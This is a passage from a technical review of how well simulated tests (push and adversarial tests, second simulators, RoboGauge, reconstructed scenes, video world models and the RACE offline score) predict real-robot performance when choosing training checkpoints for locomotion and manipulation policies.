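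An engineer who used the Isaac Gym test to choose between the two weaker methods would have picked the wrong one. The mistake would have gone unnoticed until the robot reached softer ground, because all three methods tracked speed about equally well on the laboratory floor, even though it was uneven and slippery. The comparison covers three training methods with a few seeds each, and it doesn't show whether testing on soft simulated ground can also rank the checkpoints of one run.

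The result of a push test can also depend on which side the push comes from. In *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling* (2022), a legged robot stayed upright in 100 trials that combined a 40-newton push along its direction of travel with a 25-newton push from the left. When the 25-newton push came from the right instead, the robot fell in 5 of 10 trials. *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing* (2024) reports that a stronger push does not always make a fall more likely. A test that pushes from only one side or at only one strength could therefore rank two checkpoints wrongly, even if the simulator were perfect.

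Tests on real robots can be unreliable too. According to *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* (2023), researchers have largely relied on push tests that nobody can repeat exactly and that often apply forces unrealistically.

Engineers can check a simulated disturbance directly by comparing the states it produces with recorded ones. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (Dao and Fern, 2026) compares joint positions, joint speeds and the policy's commands, none of which requires motion-capture cameras. For each quantity, the method sorts the simulated and real samples and averages the differences between values of equal rank. Correcting the simulator with this measure substantially reduced a real robot's drift, using less than five minutes of hardware data.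 An engineer could use the same measure to choose between pushes, soft ground and low friction as validation conditions.

### Trained adversaries

Random pushes can also be too easy a test. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a simple policy in simulation, with the four-legged robot ANYmal walking blind at 0.4 metres per second. They used four standard tests with forces of up to 100 newtons along each axis: a constant force, random pushes every two seconds, pushes of maximum strength every two seconds, and a brief impact. None of these made the robot fall in 1,000 trials. An adversary that learned when and where to push made it fall every time under the same force limit.

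With zero falls in 1,000 trials, the true fall rate is at most about 0.3%, but only for that kind of push. Standard pushes may therefore give every candidate checkpoint a perfect score. Human testers were not much better at finding the weakness. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the robot with a joystick, and three succeeded.

The adversary is a policy trained with PPO. It loses reward for every step the robot stays up and gains some for tilting the body, shaking it or overloading the motors. The researchers also penalise abrupt changes, because without this penalty the adversary switches between extreme forces, which real disturbances rarely do. An adversary rewarded only for lowering the robot's own reward made the robot walk badly but did not make it fall.

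They then attacked a much stronger policy that had been used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in tunnels and caves. The adversary could change the speed commands, add an error of up to 3 degrees to the robot's estimate of its orientation, and apply forces of up to 15 newtons to the feet. No single kind of attack made the robot fall, but any two together did. Testing one kind of disturbance at a time would therefore have missed the weakness.

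Shi and colleagues tested the real robot with only false commands and orientation errors, since they could not reproduce the forces accurately. When orientation errors were limited to 2 degrees, the attack failed both in simulation and on the robot. With a limit of 3 degrees, it succeeded in both, although the researchers stopped the real robot just before it hit the ground. Orientation errors of almost 3 degrees occurred during ordinary walking on a flat indoor floor, so this weakness could matter in practice.

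This is good evidence that the simulator located a real failure at about the right strength. It covers only one policy and two levels of error, so it does not show that such thresholds would rank several policies correctly. Shi and colleagues suggest using the smallest successful attack as a robustness measure, but they compared three policies this way only in simulation. Hardware tests provide a hint of agreement. After further training that included the adversary's attacks, the competition policy kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original had quickly lost it.

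The adversarial test in Khor and Weng's study had a similar design, with a separate attacker for each of the 13 policies, but it ranked them slightly less accurately than plain simulation did. The two findings are compatible because an attack measures how easily a robot running the policy can be toppled, while the real test measured how well the robot stepped in place undisturbed. The attack also drove the robot into states that ordinary stepping never reaches. An adversarial score is more relevant to a robot that will meet slopes, collisions and sensor errors, but it should still supplement a test under typical conditions.

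### A second simulator as a filter

Many robotics teams now run a policy in a second simulator before they risk the hardware. *Booster Lab* (2026), a training system for humanoids, replays each policy in MuJoCo and then in Webots, a third simulator, using the robot's own control interface.

Replaying a policy in more than one simulator can catch serious errors. *Around the World* (2026) describes a 270-gram, four-legged robot whose lower leg segments weigh about a gram each. Isaac Gym handled torque commands to these segments differently from MuJoCo, and the policy failed. The researchers found the fault by replaying one frozen policy in three simulators, and switched Isaac Gym to position commands before training the final checkpoint.

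A policy's success rate can drop sharply from one simulator to another. In *PolySim* (2025), a humanoid policy trained in Isaac Gym had a 100% success rate at imitating its reference motions there and 32% in Isaac Sim. For a policy trained in Genesis, another simulator, the success rate was 4% in Isaac Gym and 72% in Isaac Sim. How well a policy appears to transfer therefore depends heavily on which second simulator the engineer picks.

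A drop in score may also come from the simulator's settings rather than its physics engine. In *∇Mimic* (2026), a humanoid policy's score fell from 0.87 to 0.75 when the researchers switched on collisions between the robot's own limbs in the same simulator. Once two simulators used the same robot model, the scores of fully trained policies differed by at most 0.001. An engineer should therefore check that both simulators use the same robot model before blaming the policy.

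A good score in the second simulator does not guarantee good real-world performance either. *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) reports that changing MuJoCo's friction settings reduced a robot's drift, but attributes this to unrealistic grip rather than a more robust policy. In *UniLab* (2026), locomotion policies succeeded in every episode in both simulators tested, so this kind of test can help identify broken checkpoints but not choose among working ones.

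### RoboGauge: a graded score from MuJoCo

RoboGauge makes the tests in the second simulator harder, so that policies that already work get different scores. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, built it for the four-legged Unitree Go2. They train in Isaac Gym and test in MuJoCo on seven terrains: flat ground, waves, slopes up and down, stairs up and down, and obstacles. Every terrain except flat ground has ten difficulty levels. They repeat the tests on each terrain with nine friction values from 0.2 to 1.0, three of which are below the training range of 0.5 to 1.5.

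The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the highest level, L, at which the robot reaches its target in more than 80% of runs. With five runs per level, this means all five.
2. At that level, measure eight quantities, including speed errors, motor power, smoothness and the risk of slipping. Convert each to a value m between 0 and 1, where 1 is best. Within each type of manoeuvre, average only the worst half of the results.
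3. Combine the eight values into a quality score, Q, using a weighted geometric mean.
4. Calculate S = 0.09·(L − 1) + 0.19·Q, then average S over the friction values and the terrains.

A single bad result lowers the geometric mean more than it lowers the ordinary average. With equal weights, seven values of 0.9 and one of 0.1 have a geometric mean of 0.68 and an ordinary average of 0.80. S depends mainly on difficulty, because one extra level raises it as much as an increase of 0.47 in Q.

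The first step adds noise, because a policy that succeeds 80% of the time at some level will pass all five runs only about a third of the time. Two equally good checkpoints can therefore easily end up a level apart. Averaging over the many combinations of terrain and friction reduces this noise, but a difference of a few hundredths between neighbouring checkpoints would need repeated tests to confirm.

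During training, the RoboGauge score stayed stable while the difficulty level that the robots reached in Isaac Gym kept fluctuating. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that training levels misrepresent performance. A stable score is easier to use in a stopping rule, but it could also mean that RoboGauge misses real changes between late checkpoints. Only hardware trials of several checkpoints from the run could settle this.

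### RoboGauge scores against the real robot

Wu and colleagues took a single policy that had done well in training but badly on the robot, and used motion-capture cameras to measure its real performance on flat ground and on stairs. On average, the MuJoCo measurements were closer to the real ones than those from Isaac Gym, with the greatest improvement in turning. On stairs, the real robot scored 0.27 for following turn commands, compared with 0.25 in MuJoCo and 0.57 in Isaac Gym.

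However, MuJoCo's average error for following linear speed commands was 0.087, about four times Isaac Gym's 0.022. The test used only one policy, so it shows how accurately the simulator measures a policy but not whether the simulator ranks several policies correctly.

The second part allows a small comparison of rankings, because four controllers have both a RoboGauge score and results on the robot. One is Wu and colleagues' own, and the other three are earlier methods they retrained. The stair results are apparently the number of steps climbed.

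| Controller | RoboGauge score | Survived a sideways pull of 80–100 N | Steps climbed on slippery stairs | Climbed a 30 cm obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 0.671 | 18 of 20 | 85 of 85 | 17 of 20 |
| CTS | 0.579 | 11 of 20 | 18 of 85 | 0 of 20 |
| HIM | 0.538 | 8 of 20 | 24 of 85 | 0 of 20 |
| DreamWaQ | 0.505 | 7 of 20 | 12 of 85 | 0 of 20 |

The paper reports no correlation, but its table gives a rank correlation of 1.0 for the pulls and 0.8 for the stairs. A random ordering of four policies would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching the pull ranking exactly. RoboGauge clearly identified the best controller. Its order for the other three is much less certain, since chance could explain the differences between 11, 8 and 7 successes out of 20.

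The scores are also a poor guide to the size of the real differences. On the simulated stairs, CTS scored 0.68 and Wu and colleagues' controller scored 0.76, averaged over both directions. On the real stairs, CTS climbed 18 steps and Wu and colleagues' controller climbed 85. An engineer could use such a score to decide which controller to try first, but not to estimate how often it will fall.

These results don't test checkpoint selection, because the four controllers use different training methods and are therefore easier to tell apart than neighbouring checkpoints. Wu and colleagues trained each method with three seeds and kept the model with the highest RoboGauge score. They report no hardware results for the models they rejected, so their results don't show whether this choice improved real performance. HIM and DreamWaQ also received slower speed commands in simulation than the other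 two controllers, which made their test easier.

A team that already deploys several candidates could make the missing comparison with little extra work. In *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion* (2025), the researchers select the top few policies in simulation, run them all on the robot and choose the one that performs best there. Also running a few policies that ranked lower in simulation would show whether the initial selection had excluded good ones.

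### Which outcome the simulator counts

A success rate measured correctly in simulation can still leave out what matters on the real robot. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of choosing which conditions an ANYmal robot practises most. Its own method favours conditions in which a second network predicts danger. On simulated stairs, policies trained this way succeeded in 87.8% of runs on average, compared with 86.7% for the standard method, a difference smaller than the variation between training seeds.

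On a real staircase, the two policies also completed almost the same number of trips, 50 of 50 and 49 of 50. But the standard policy hit the stairs with a lower leg in 33 of its 50 trips, and the other never did. An engineer who ranked the policies by simulated success would have rated them nearly equal, even though the standard policy's collisions could damage the robot.

Ovinnikov and colleagues ran a larger hardware test on a step 25 centimetres high, with three training seeds per method and 100 crossings per seed. They tested the final checkpoint of every run and did not use hardware results to choose checkpoints, so the checkpoints were not cherry-picked. A third method, learning progress, favours conditions in which the policy's return is changing.

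| Method | Simulated success on the hardest terrain mix | Real crossings with a lower-leg collision, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.1% | 25.7 |
| Learning progress | 92.8% | 29.0 |
| Predicted danger | 93.3% | 10.7 |

Learning progress was nearly as good as the best method in simulation, but no better than the standard method on the real step. The two sets of results differ in more than the setting, though, because the simulated figures come from a public benchmark and count torso contact as failure, while the hardware policies came from the company's production system. The mismatch is therefore a reason not to substitute one measure for another, and weaker evidence that the simulator ranked the methods wrongly.

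Smoothness of movement may carry over from simulation to real robots somewhat better. In *Mind the Phase*, Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026) ran ten policies for Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot in simulation and on the robot, five from each of two network designs. In simulation, one design had about half as much joint jitter (rapid shaking that doesn't help the commanded movement) as the other. That design also shook less on the real robot and followed speed commands more accurately.

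Tracking several outcomes guards against improving one at the expense of another. In the step test, the method that reduced lower-leg collisions also produced about twice as many foot scuffs as learning progress did (29.0 versus 14.3 per 100 crossings). Its training had counted contact with the thighs and lower legs as dangerous, but not the feet. A robustness score with the same definition of danger would have shown only the reduction in collisions.

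## Evidence from navigation and manipulation

Many walking policies use only joint angles and body motion, but most robots that drive through rooms or handle objects rely on cameras. A simulator used to evaluate their policies must therefore reproduce how a scene looks as well as how it moves. This section first covers navigation and robot-hand policies trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, then manipulation policies, most of which were trained to imitate human demonstrations.

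### A room and its virtual copy

Kadian and colleagues tested nine navigation policies on a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot and in a virtual copy of the same room. They placed tall cardboard boxes in the room in three arrangements, from sparse to crowded, and scanned each arrangement with a 3D camera. With each policy, the robot drove the same five routes per arrangement, three times each, in both the real and the virtual room. This gave 45 real and 45 simulated runs per policy, or 810 in total. A run succeeded if the robot issued its stop command within 20 centimetres of the goal.

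The policies had trained with a version of PPO for 500 million steps in scans of other buildings. They differed in their sensors and training simulator settings. The researchers took only the checkpoint from each run that scored best in simulated validation homes, so the study compares nine training set-ups rather than neighbouring checkpoints.

Under the settings of a 2019 simulation competition, nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in the virtual room, while real success rates varied widely. Much of the mismatch came from a flaw in how the simulator handled collisions. When the simulated robot hit a wall at an angle, it slid along the wall, and the policies learned to use this to shorten their paths. The real robot's bump sensors stop it on contact.

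The flaw also distorted a second measure, success weighted by path length (SPL), which gives more credit for shorter routes. The simulator measured each slide as a straight line, even when that line passed through a wall. Some routes therefore appeared shorter than the shortest possible one.

The researchers then varied whether the robot could slide and how much motor noise the simulator added. Agreement was best with no sliding and no noise.

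| | Competition settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between simulated and real success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation between simulated and real SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order by SPL, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

Tuning on the same nine policies introduces selection bias, and the improvement may also not extend beyond this room. The paper also reports each policy's SPL in a set of simulated homes. Those scores correlate with SPL in the real room at about 0.74 with sliding and 0.24 without it, the opposite of the pattern in the virtual copy. With nine policies, both figures are very uncertain. Still, the three policies trained with sliding scored only 0.32 to 0.36 in the homes with sliding off, but 0.58 to 0.64 on the real robot. Settings that predict performance well in one room may therefore not make scores from other rooms equally useful.

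Among the three policies with a colour camera, the one trained with sliding performed best in reality, with an SPL of 0.61 compared with 0.33 and 0.44 for the two trained without it. Those two had also trained with motor noise, so sliding may not explain the difference. Sliding did inflate the first policy's simulated score, which fell from 0.80 to 0.64 when the researchers turned it off.

The motor noise result matters for choosing perturbations because adding the noise made the simulator a worse predictor, even though the noise model came from motion-capture measurements of the robot. Kadian and colleagues suspect that the model did not match the robot's movement in this room. Extra randomness also makes an average over 45 runs less precise, which would lower the correlation even if the noise were realistic. Degrading the scan by removing 5% of the triangles in the virtual room's surface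 also reduced the correlation, by 23%.

### A stopping signal for a robot hand

In *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer of RL Policies with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba (2020) proposed a score that requires recordings from the real robot but no new trials. They worked with a robotic hand that turns a block to match a series of target orientations. Their policies were trained with automatic domain randomisation, which widens the range of simulated physics as the policy improves. Engineers using automatic domain randomisation have no obvious way to tell when the range is wide enough.

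The score comes from a second network, which trains on the same simulated data as the policy and learns to predict how the state will change after each action. The researchers then test this network on about 500 recorded movements of real hands:

transfer metric = −(1/N) · Σ log P(observed change in state | state, action)

A lower value means better predictions. The reasoning is that if the network predicts the real hand well, the simulations that both it and the policy learned from probably resemble reality.

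They tested eight checkpoints from three training runs on a real robot hand, with 20 episodes each. The last column gives the average number of successful rotations per episode.

| Run | Days of training | Transfer metric | Real rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 80.7 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 61.6 | 3.35 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 59.4 | 3.95 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 58.6 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 58.8 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 73.7 | 1.90 |
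| 3 | 5.2 | 59.0 | 3.15 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 63.0 | 2.55 |

The metric correctly orders all seven pairs in which both checkpoints come from the same run, but training time alone correctly orders five of them. The other two pairs are the last two checkpoints of runs 2 and 3, where the later checkpoint did slightly worse. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.96 and p = 0.43), so the evidence that the metric orders checkpoints better than training time does is weak.

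The evidence for using the metric as a stopping signal has the same problem. In run 1, the metric was nearly flat between the second and third checkpoints, and real performance did not rise significantly. But the p-value of 0.54 implies a 95% interval for the change of roughly −1.4 to 2.6 rotations, so the true gain could have been as large as the 1.8 rotations gained between the first two checkpoints.

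The metric is also a poor guide to absolute performance. The last checkpoint of run 1 and an older policy trained with the same algorithm both had a metric of 59.4, but the older policy averaged 30.7 rotations, nearly eight times as many as the checkpoint. Another older policy had a better metric, 55.4, but achieved only 17.3 rotations.

The condition of the hand may explain part of such differences. Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba deployed the same Rubik's Cube policy eight times, on three hands with different amounts of wear and calibration error, and its average ranged from 4.3 to 20.3 rotations. When they tested the eight block-turning checkpoints, they therefore cycled through the policies, running five episodes of each at a time until every policy had 20. Otherwise, a checkpoint could have seemed worse just because they tested it later, on a more worn hand.

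### From photographs to reconstructed scenes

Most of the manipulation policies in the rest of this section learned by imitation, largely from demonstrations that people recorded on real robots. The navigation policies learned to slide because sliding increased their reward in simulation, but a policy trained only on real demonstrations cannot have learned to exploit the simulator's errors. Simulated scores could therefore be more reliable for policies trained by imitation than for checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning in the same simulator.

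SIMPLER, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an influential early attempt to score such policies in simulation. It places a simulated robot and objects over a photograph of the real scene, much like green-screen filming. This works only for a fixed camera, but many newer policies also use a camera on the robot's wrist, whose background changes whenever the arm moves.

In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) solved this problem with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scanned scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs that software can draw from any viewpoint. They scanned the workspace with a phone and corrected the colours to match the robot's cameras. They modelled each soft object as a network of masses and springs, and fitted the springs' stiffness to a video of a person handling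 the object.

The researchers trained four kinds of imitation policy, using 39 to 60 real demonstrations per task, and saved checkpoints during training. The tasks were packing a plush sloth into a small box, threading a rope through a clip and pushing a T-shaped block to a target. They ran 43 checkpoints on the real arm and in simulation, from matching starting positions. For each task, the table gives the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates across all of that task's checkpoints. IsaacLab, a general-purpose simulator, could not model the plush toy stably.

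| Simulator | Toy packing | Rope | T-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.915 |
| Without colour correction | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.529 |
| Without fitted physics | 0.694 | 0.832 | 0.905 |
| IsaacLab | – | 0.237 | 0.649 |

The simulator details that mattered most depended on the task. Changing the friction of the rigid T-block barely affected the correlation between simulated and real performance, but leaving the colours uncorrected made the policies push the block differently. For the soft toy, fitting the physics mattered more than correcting the colours. An engineer who has validated a simulator on one task should therefore check it again on the next.

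### Success curves that rose and fell together

The study also tracked success rates during training. For toy packing with Diffusion Policy, one of the four imitation methods, simulated and real success both peaked at 5,000 iterations and fell substantially by 7,000, the end of training. An engineer who deployed the last checkpoint would have missed a better one that could have been found in simulation, without any real trials. For the rope task with Pi-0, a vision-language-action model, performance peaked at around 20,000 of 30,000 iterations.

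This is the most direct evidence that simulated scores can identify a good stopping point for manipulation, but each point comes from only 20 episodes for toy packing, 27 for the rope and 16 for the T-block. If a checkpoint succeeds in 16 of 20 episodes, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 58% to 92%. Each curve also has only about four checkpoints. Two unrelated curves of that length would peak at the same checkpoint a quarter of the time, and there were about eleven pairs of curves from which to choose an example. In toy packing, the two curves also decline similarly after the peak, which makes coincidence less likely.

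Zhang, Sha and colleagues later ran every policy from 200 simulated starting positions, and the correlations with real success stayed at about 0.9 or higher. The extra runs made the simulated scores more precise, but the real scores still came from 16 to 27 episodes.

They also replayed the real robot's recorded commands in the simulator. The policy does not react to images during a replay, so any difference in outcome comes from the physics or the starting position. The replay matched the real outcome in 91% of T-block episodes, 87% of rope episodes and 79% of toy-packing episodes.

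In toy packing, 37 of the robot's failures became successes in the replay, and 25 of its successes became failures. These errors largely cancelled out, leaving 143 successes in the replay and 131 on the robot, out of 300 episodes. A simulator can estimate a success rate fairly well even if it gets one episode in five wrong. To rank checkpoints correctly, the errors must also balance in a similar way for each checkpoint.

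The starting positions covered roughly the same range as the demonstrations, and the tests added no other perturbation. The curves therefore support validation in a realistic simulator, but they don't show whether success would peak at the same point under harder conditions.

### Three simulators against one robot

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* does include perturbations. It ran five vision-language-action policies 11,800 times in simulation and 1,115 times on a real arm. Each combination of policy, task and perturbation had 20 simulated rollouts but only five real ones. The table gives the rank correlation between each simulator's ordering of the policies and their ordering on the real arm.

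| Perturbation | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality and lighting | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Object positions | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Wording of instructions | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 0.5 | – | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.575 | 0.400 | 0.700 |

SIMPLER has no test with unfamiliar objects, so its average covers only three perturbations. On those three, VLA-Arena averages 0.60 and REALM still averages 0.70. Without the test of images and lighting, REALM would lose its lead, and VLA-Arena would be slightly ahead, at 0.77 to 0.73. An engineer who expects steady lighting but varied instructions could reasonably prefer VLA-Arena.

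VLA-Arena's zero for images and lighting matters less if the aim is to pick one policy, because the simulator's top-ranked policy was second best on the real arm. However, the simulator ranked the best real policy fourth and the worst one second.

In eight of the 11 comparisons, the policy that ranked first in simulation was also the best on the real arm. However, π0.5 was the best real policy under three of the four perturbations, so always choosing it without running any simulation would also have been right eight times. The simulators may still be useful for ranking the other policies, but these results do not show that they help identify the best policy.

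Two tests with the same name can also measure different things. REALM's original test of object positions left the target object in place and changed only the objects around it. A policy that had memorised one arm movement could pass, so the researchers moved the target as well. To test unfamiliar objects, they used each simulator's own set, so part of the difference between 0.5 and 0.7 may come from the objects.

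The researchers also checked whether mismatched objects could explain the simulators' different rankings. In REALM, they replaced the banana in one task with corn, a courgette, a hot dog, a carrot and a cucumber in turn. Success rates changed, but the policies ranked in the same order. The researchers conclude that a simulator's overall realism matters more than the exact objects. This is plausible, but it rests on one task in one simulator.

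### Which perturbations do the most damage

A simulator used for a robustness score should also reproduce how much each perturbation lowers performance. REALM was the only simulator whose ranking of all four perturbations by rescaled sensitivity, as given earlier, matched the real arm's.

If a simulator misranks which perturbations cause the most failures, an engineer can choose the wrong checkpoint. For example, choosing checkpoints by their worst-case score in VLA-Arena would mostly favor tolerance of moved objects, although unfamiliar objects caused more failures in reality.

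The researchers compared REALM's sensitivities with the real ones for 20 combinations of policy and perturbation, and found a rank correlation of 0.924. That figure seems more precise than it is, because the policies mostly share the same pattern. If all five are most sensitive to unfamiliar objects, a simulator that reproduces this one fact matches five values at once.

The paper also reports that simulators that ranked policies more accurately were better at reproducing the pattern of damage. This claim is based on only three simulators, one of which lacks a perturbation, so it is a reasonable hypothesis but not an established rule.

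### Extra training in the simulator

A policy trained on real images may fail in a simulator only because the simulated images differ from those it was trained on. The researchers tried to remove this problem by fine-tuning each policy on a few demonstrations recorded in REALM, then compared the simulated scores with the real results again.

| Agreement with the real arm | No extra training | 10 demonstrations per task |
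|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of policies | 0.700 | 0.875 |
| MMRV | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Rank correlation of sensitivities | 0.924 | 0.955 |
| Average error in sensitivities | 0.110 | 0.041 |

The extra training made the simulated results resemble the real ones more closely, but it did not always raise success rates. Some policies became worse at stacking a cube, for example.

Five demonstrations per task gave part of the improvement. With 20, the policy ranking was still reasonable, but the sensitivities matched reality less well than with no extra training. The paper attributes this to the simplicity of the simulated tasks. A policy that trains on them for too long fits the movements that work in one familiar scene. It can then succeed without relying much on the instruction, so rewording the instruction hardly affects it in simulation. Rewording still causes failures on the real robot,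 so the simulated sensitivities diverge from the real ones.

Fine-tuning also complicates checkpoint selection because it changes the weights being compared. Every checkpoint would need the same extra training, and the simulator would then rank the adapted copies instead of the originals. The published settings specify 10,000 training steps, which might erase a small difference between neighbouring checkpoints. Before relying on this method, an engineer should check on a few checkpoints that the adapted copies rank in the same order in simulation as the originals do on the robot.

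### Simulators that generate video

Some recent evaluators replace the physics engine with a *learned video simulator*. The policy receives an image and chooses an action, and a video model generates the next image from that action and the preceding images. This repeats until the episode ends. Nobody has to model the objects or measure their friction, but small errors can accumulate as the model generates images from its own earlier output, and an object may change shape or vanish.

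*RoboWorld* tries to stop such errors from counting against the policy. A vision-language model scores progress in the generated video from 0 to 5, so a policy that picks up the right object gets some credit even if the object later disappears. With a pass-or-fail score, the rank correlation with real results fell from 0.970 to 0.922.

*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) trained a much smaller video model for each task, using about 600 episodes of a real robot interacting with the objects. *WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) kept a physics engine and built its scenes from panoramic photographs. The table compares the three evaluations, all of which used policies trained by imitation.

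| Simulator | Type | What the researchers paired | Policies | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboWorld* | Learned video | 4,186 simulated rollouts with a real-robot leaderboard, using starting images from the real tests | 8 general-purpose policies | Pearson 0.989, Spearman 0.970 |
| Wang and colleagues | Learned video | Simulated and real scores from 20 matched starts in each of 4 tasks | 4 methods, including intermediate checkpoints | Strong positive correlation in all 4 tasks |
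| Lu and colleagues | Reconstructed scenes | Average success over 3 tasks, at 4 levels of unfamiliarity | 4 methods | Pearson 0.91 |

The Pearson correlation of 0.91 measures something different from the others, because Lu and colleagues seem to have trained the simulated and real policies separately. The simulated policies learned from 100 simulated demonstrations per task, and the real ones from 50 real demonstrations. The result therefore applies to choosing a training method rather than a saved checkpoint. It is encouraging for that purpose, because the four methods ranked in the same order in simulation and in real tests when the scenes, the objects or both were unfamiliar. In familiar conditions, the only discrepancy was a tie for second place.

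Wang and colleagues drew their 20 starts from the range on which they had trained the video model, so the test scenes resembled the training data. Even so, scores were slightly higher in the simulator than on the real robot in three of the four tasks. The Veo simulator discussed earlier had the opposite error, giving scores that were too low. A learned simulator's success rates therefore need checking against real trials before anyone uses them to decide whether a robot is ready to deploy.

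Learned video simulators also limit which perturbations can be tested. An engineer can edit the starting image, reword the instruction or add noise to the actions, but a video model has no setting for mass or friction. A physics engine is still the easier way to test a policy with a slippery object or a heavier load.

### Neighbouring checkpoints

*RoboWorld* shows that ranking very different policies can require little realism. The researchers edited the starting images to place the robot in spacecraft interiors, mine tunnels, disaster sites and other unusual places, then compared the simulated scores with the same real-world leaderboard, whose trials took place in ordinary settings. The Pearson correlation was still 0.970.

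The eight policies evidently differ so much in general ability that the stronger ones do better almost anywhere, which makes simulated scores useful for choosing between models. But if scores from an imaginary spacecraft predict the leaderboard almost as well as scores from the original scenes, a high correlation does not show that the simulator reproduces any particular scene accurately.

Two neighbouring checkpoints may differ only in when the gripper closes or how hard it presses, and simulators often model this kind of contact inaccurately. If the errors affected both checkpoints equally, their ranking would stay the same, but correlations across dissimilar policies don't show whether this is the case.

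Two studies, one by Zhang, Sha and colleagues and one by Wang and colleagues, come closer because they include intermediate checkpoints, but both combine early and late checkpoints, and different training methods, in the same correlations. A simulator can therefore achieve a high correlation by separating half-trained policies from finished ones. A more informative analysis would calculate agreement within each run, using only the checkpoints after success has levelled off.

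Such an analysis needs far more real trials than these studies ran. If two checkpoints truly succeed 80% and 85% of the time, they will be ranked correctly after 20 real trials each only about two times in three. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 900 trials per checkpoint. A LoCoBot run lasted about six minutes, so that would be about 90 hours of testing for each checkpoint.

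## Adding recorded trajectories and a few real trials

Few teams can run 900 real trials of every checkpoint, but many have recordings of successful runs and can manage a few dozen trials. An engineer can use the recordings to rank checkpoints without running them, then use the trials to correct simulated scores or choose between finalists.

### Ranking checkpoints without rollouts

Engineers who train a policy by imitation often hold out some demonstrations, give each checkpoint the recorded observations, and prefer the checkpoint whose actions are closest on average to the recorded ones. *RACE*, from November 2026, describes two problems with that average. Many deviations are harmless because the robot corrects them a moment later. After a serious deviation, the robot would no longer be where the recording shows it, so agreement with the rest of the recording means little.

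The RACE method scores a checkpoint in four steps:

1. For each recorded observation, find the most similar observations in the held-out successful trajectories and measure how much the actions taken there differ from each other. A chosen quantile of these differences becomes the threshold, η.
2. Measure the deviation δ between the checkpoint's action and the recorded one. The step score p is 1 if δ is within the threshold, and exp(1 − δ/η) otherwise.
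3. At each step, multiply all the step scores so far: C_t = p₁·p₂·…·p_t.
4. Average C_t over the trajectory, then over all trajectories.

The threshold is tight where successful runs agree, such as when placing a part, and loose where many movements work. Suppose a checkpoint makes one error in a ten-step trajectory, and the error is three times the threshold. That step scores exp(−2), or 0.14. The whole trajectory scores 0.31 if the error comes at step 3 and 0.83 if it comes at step 9. A checkpoint that deviates at every step but stays within the threshold scores 1.

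The multiplication assumes that the robot never recovers from an error above the threshold. A checkpoint that exceeds the threshold by 5% at each of 100 steps scores only 0.19, even if it completes the task every time.

The simulated tests covered eight two-armed manipulation tasks, with ten training runs per task and 12 checkpoints per run. The researchers measured each checkpoint's true success with 200 rollouts, and every ranking method used the same ten held-out demonstrations. Validation loss is the training loss computed on those demonstrations. Off-manifold norm measures how far an action is from the actions experts took in similar states.

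| Method | Rank correlation | Best checkpoint ranked first | Best in top three | Best in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 0.83 | 44% | 75% | 95% |
| Off-manifold norm | 0.60 | 25% | 54% | 72% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 31% | 59% | 75% |
| Mean squared error | −0.22 | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| Random order | 0 | 8% | 25% | 42% |

RACE is therefore better for shortlisting checkpoints than for choosing the final one. A shortlist of three would have left out the best checkpoint in a quarter of the runs, and real trials on those three could not have identified it. A shortlist of five would have included it in 95% of runs.

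The rank correlation for validation loss varied widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. It was above 0.75 on six of the eight tasks, and higher than RACE's on two of those six, but it was −0.40 and −0.89 on the other two. RACE's correlation was positive on all eight. An engineer with a new task can't tell in advance whether the correlation for validation loss will be strongly positive or negative.

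Across all tasks and types of recording, RACE's average correlation was 0.80 with settings tuned to each task and 0.69 with one shared group of settings. Someone starting on a new task has no success rates to tune against, so 0.69 is the safer expectation.

### RACE on real robots and for reinforcement learning

The real-robot tests used one type of arm and two kinds of imitation-trained policy, with three tasks for each policy. Testing ten checkpoints per task, with 30 rollouts per checkpoint, took 1,800 real trials. RACE agreed with real success better than the other methods did for both kinds of policy. For the smaller policy, validation loss and mean squared error ranked the checkpoints in nearly the reverse of their true order.

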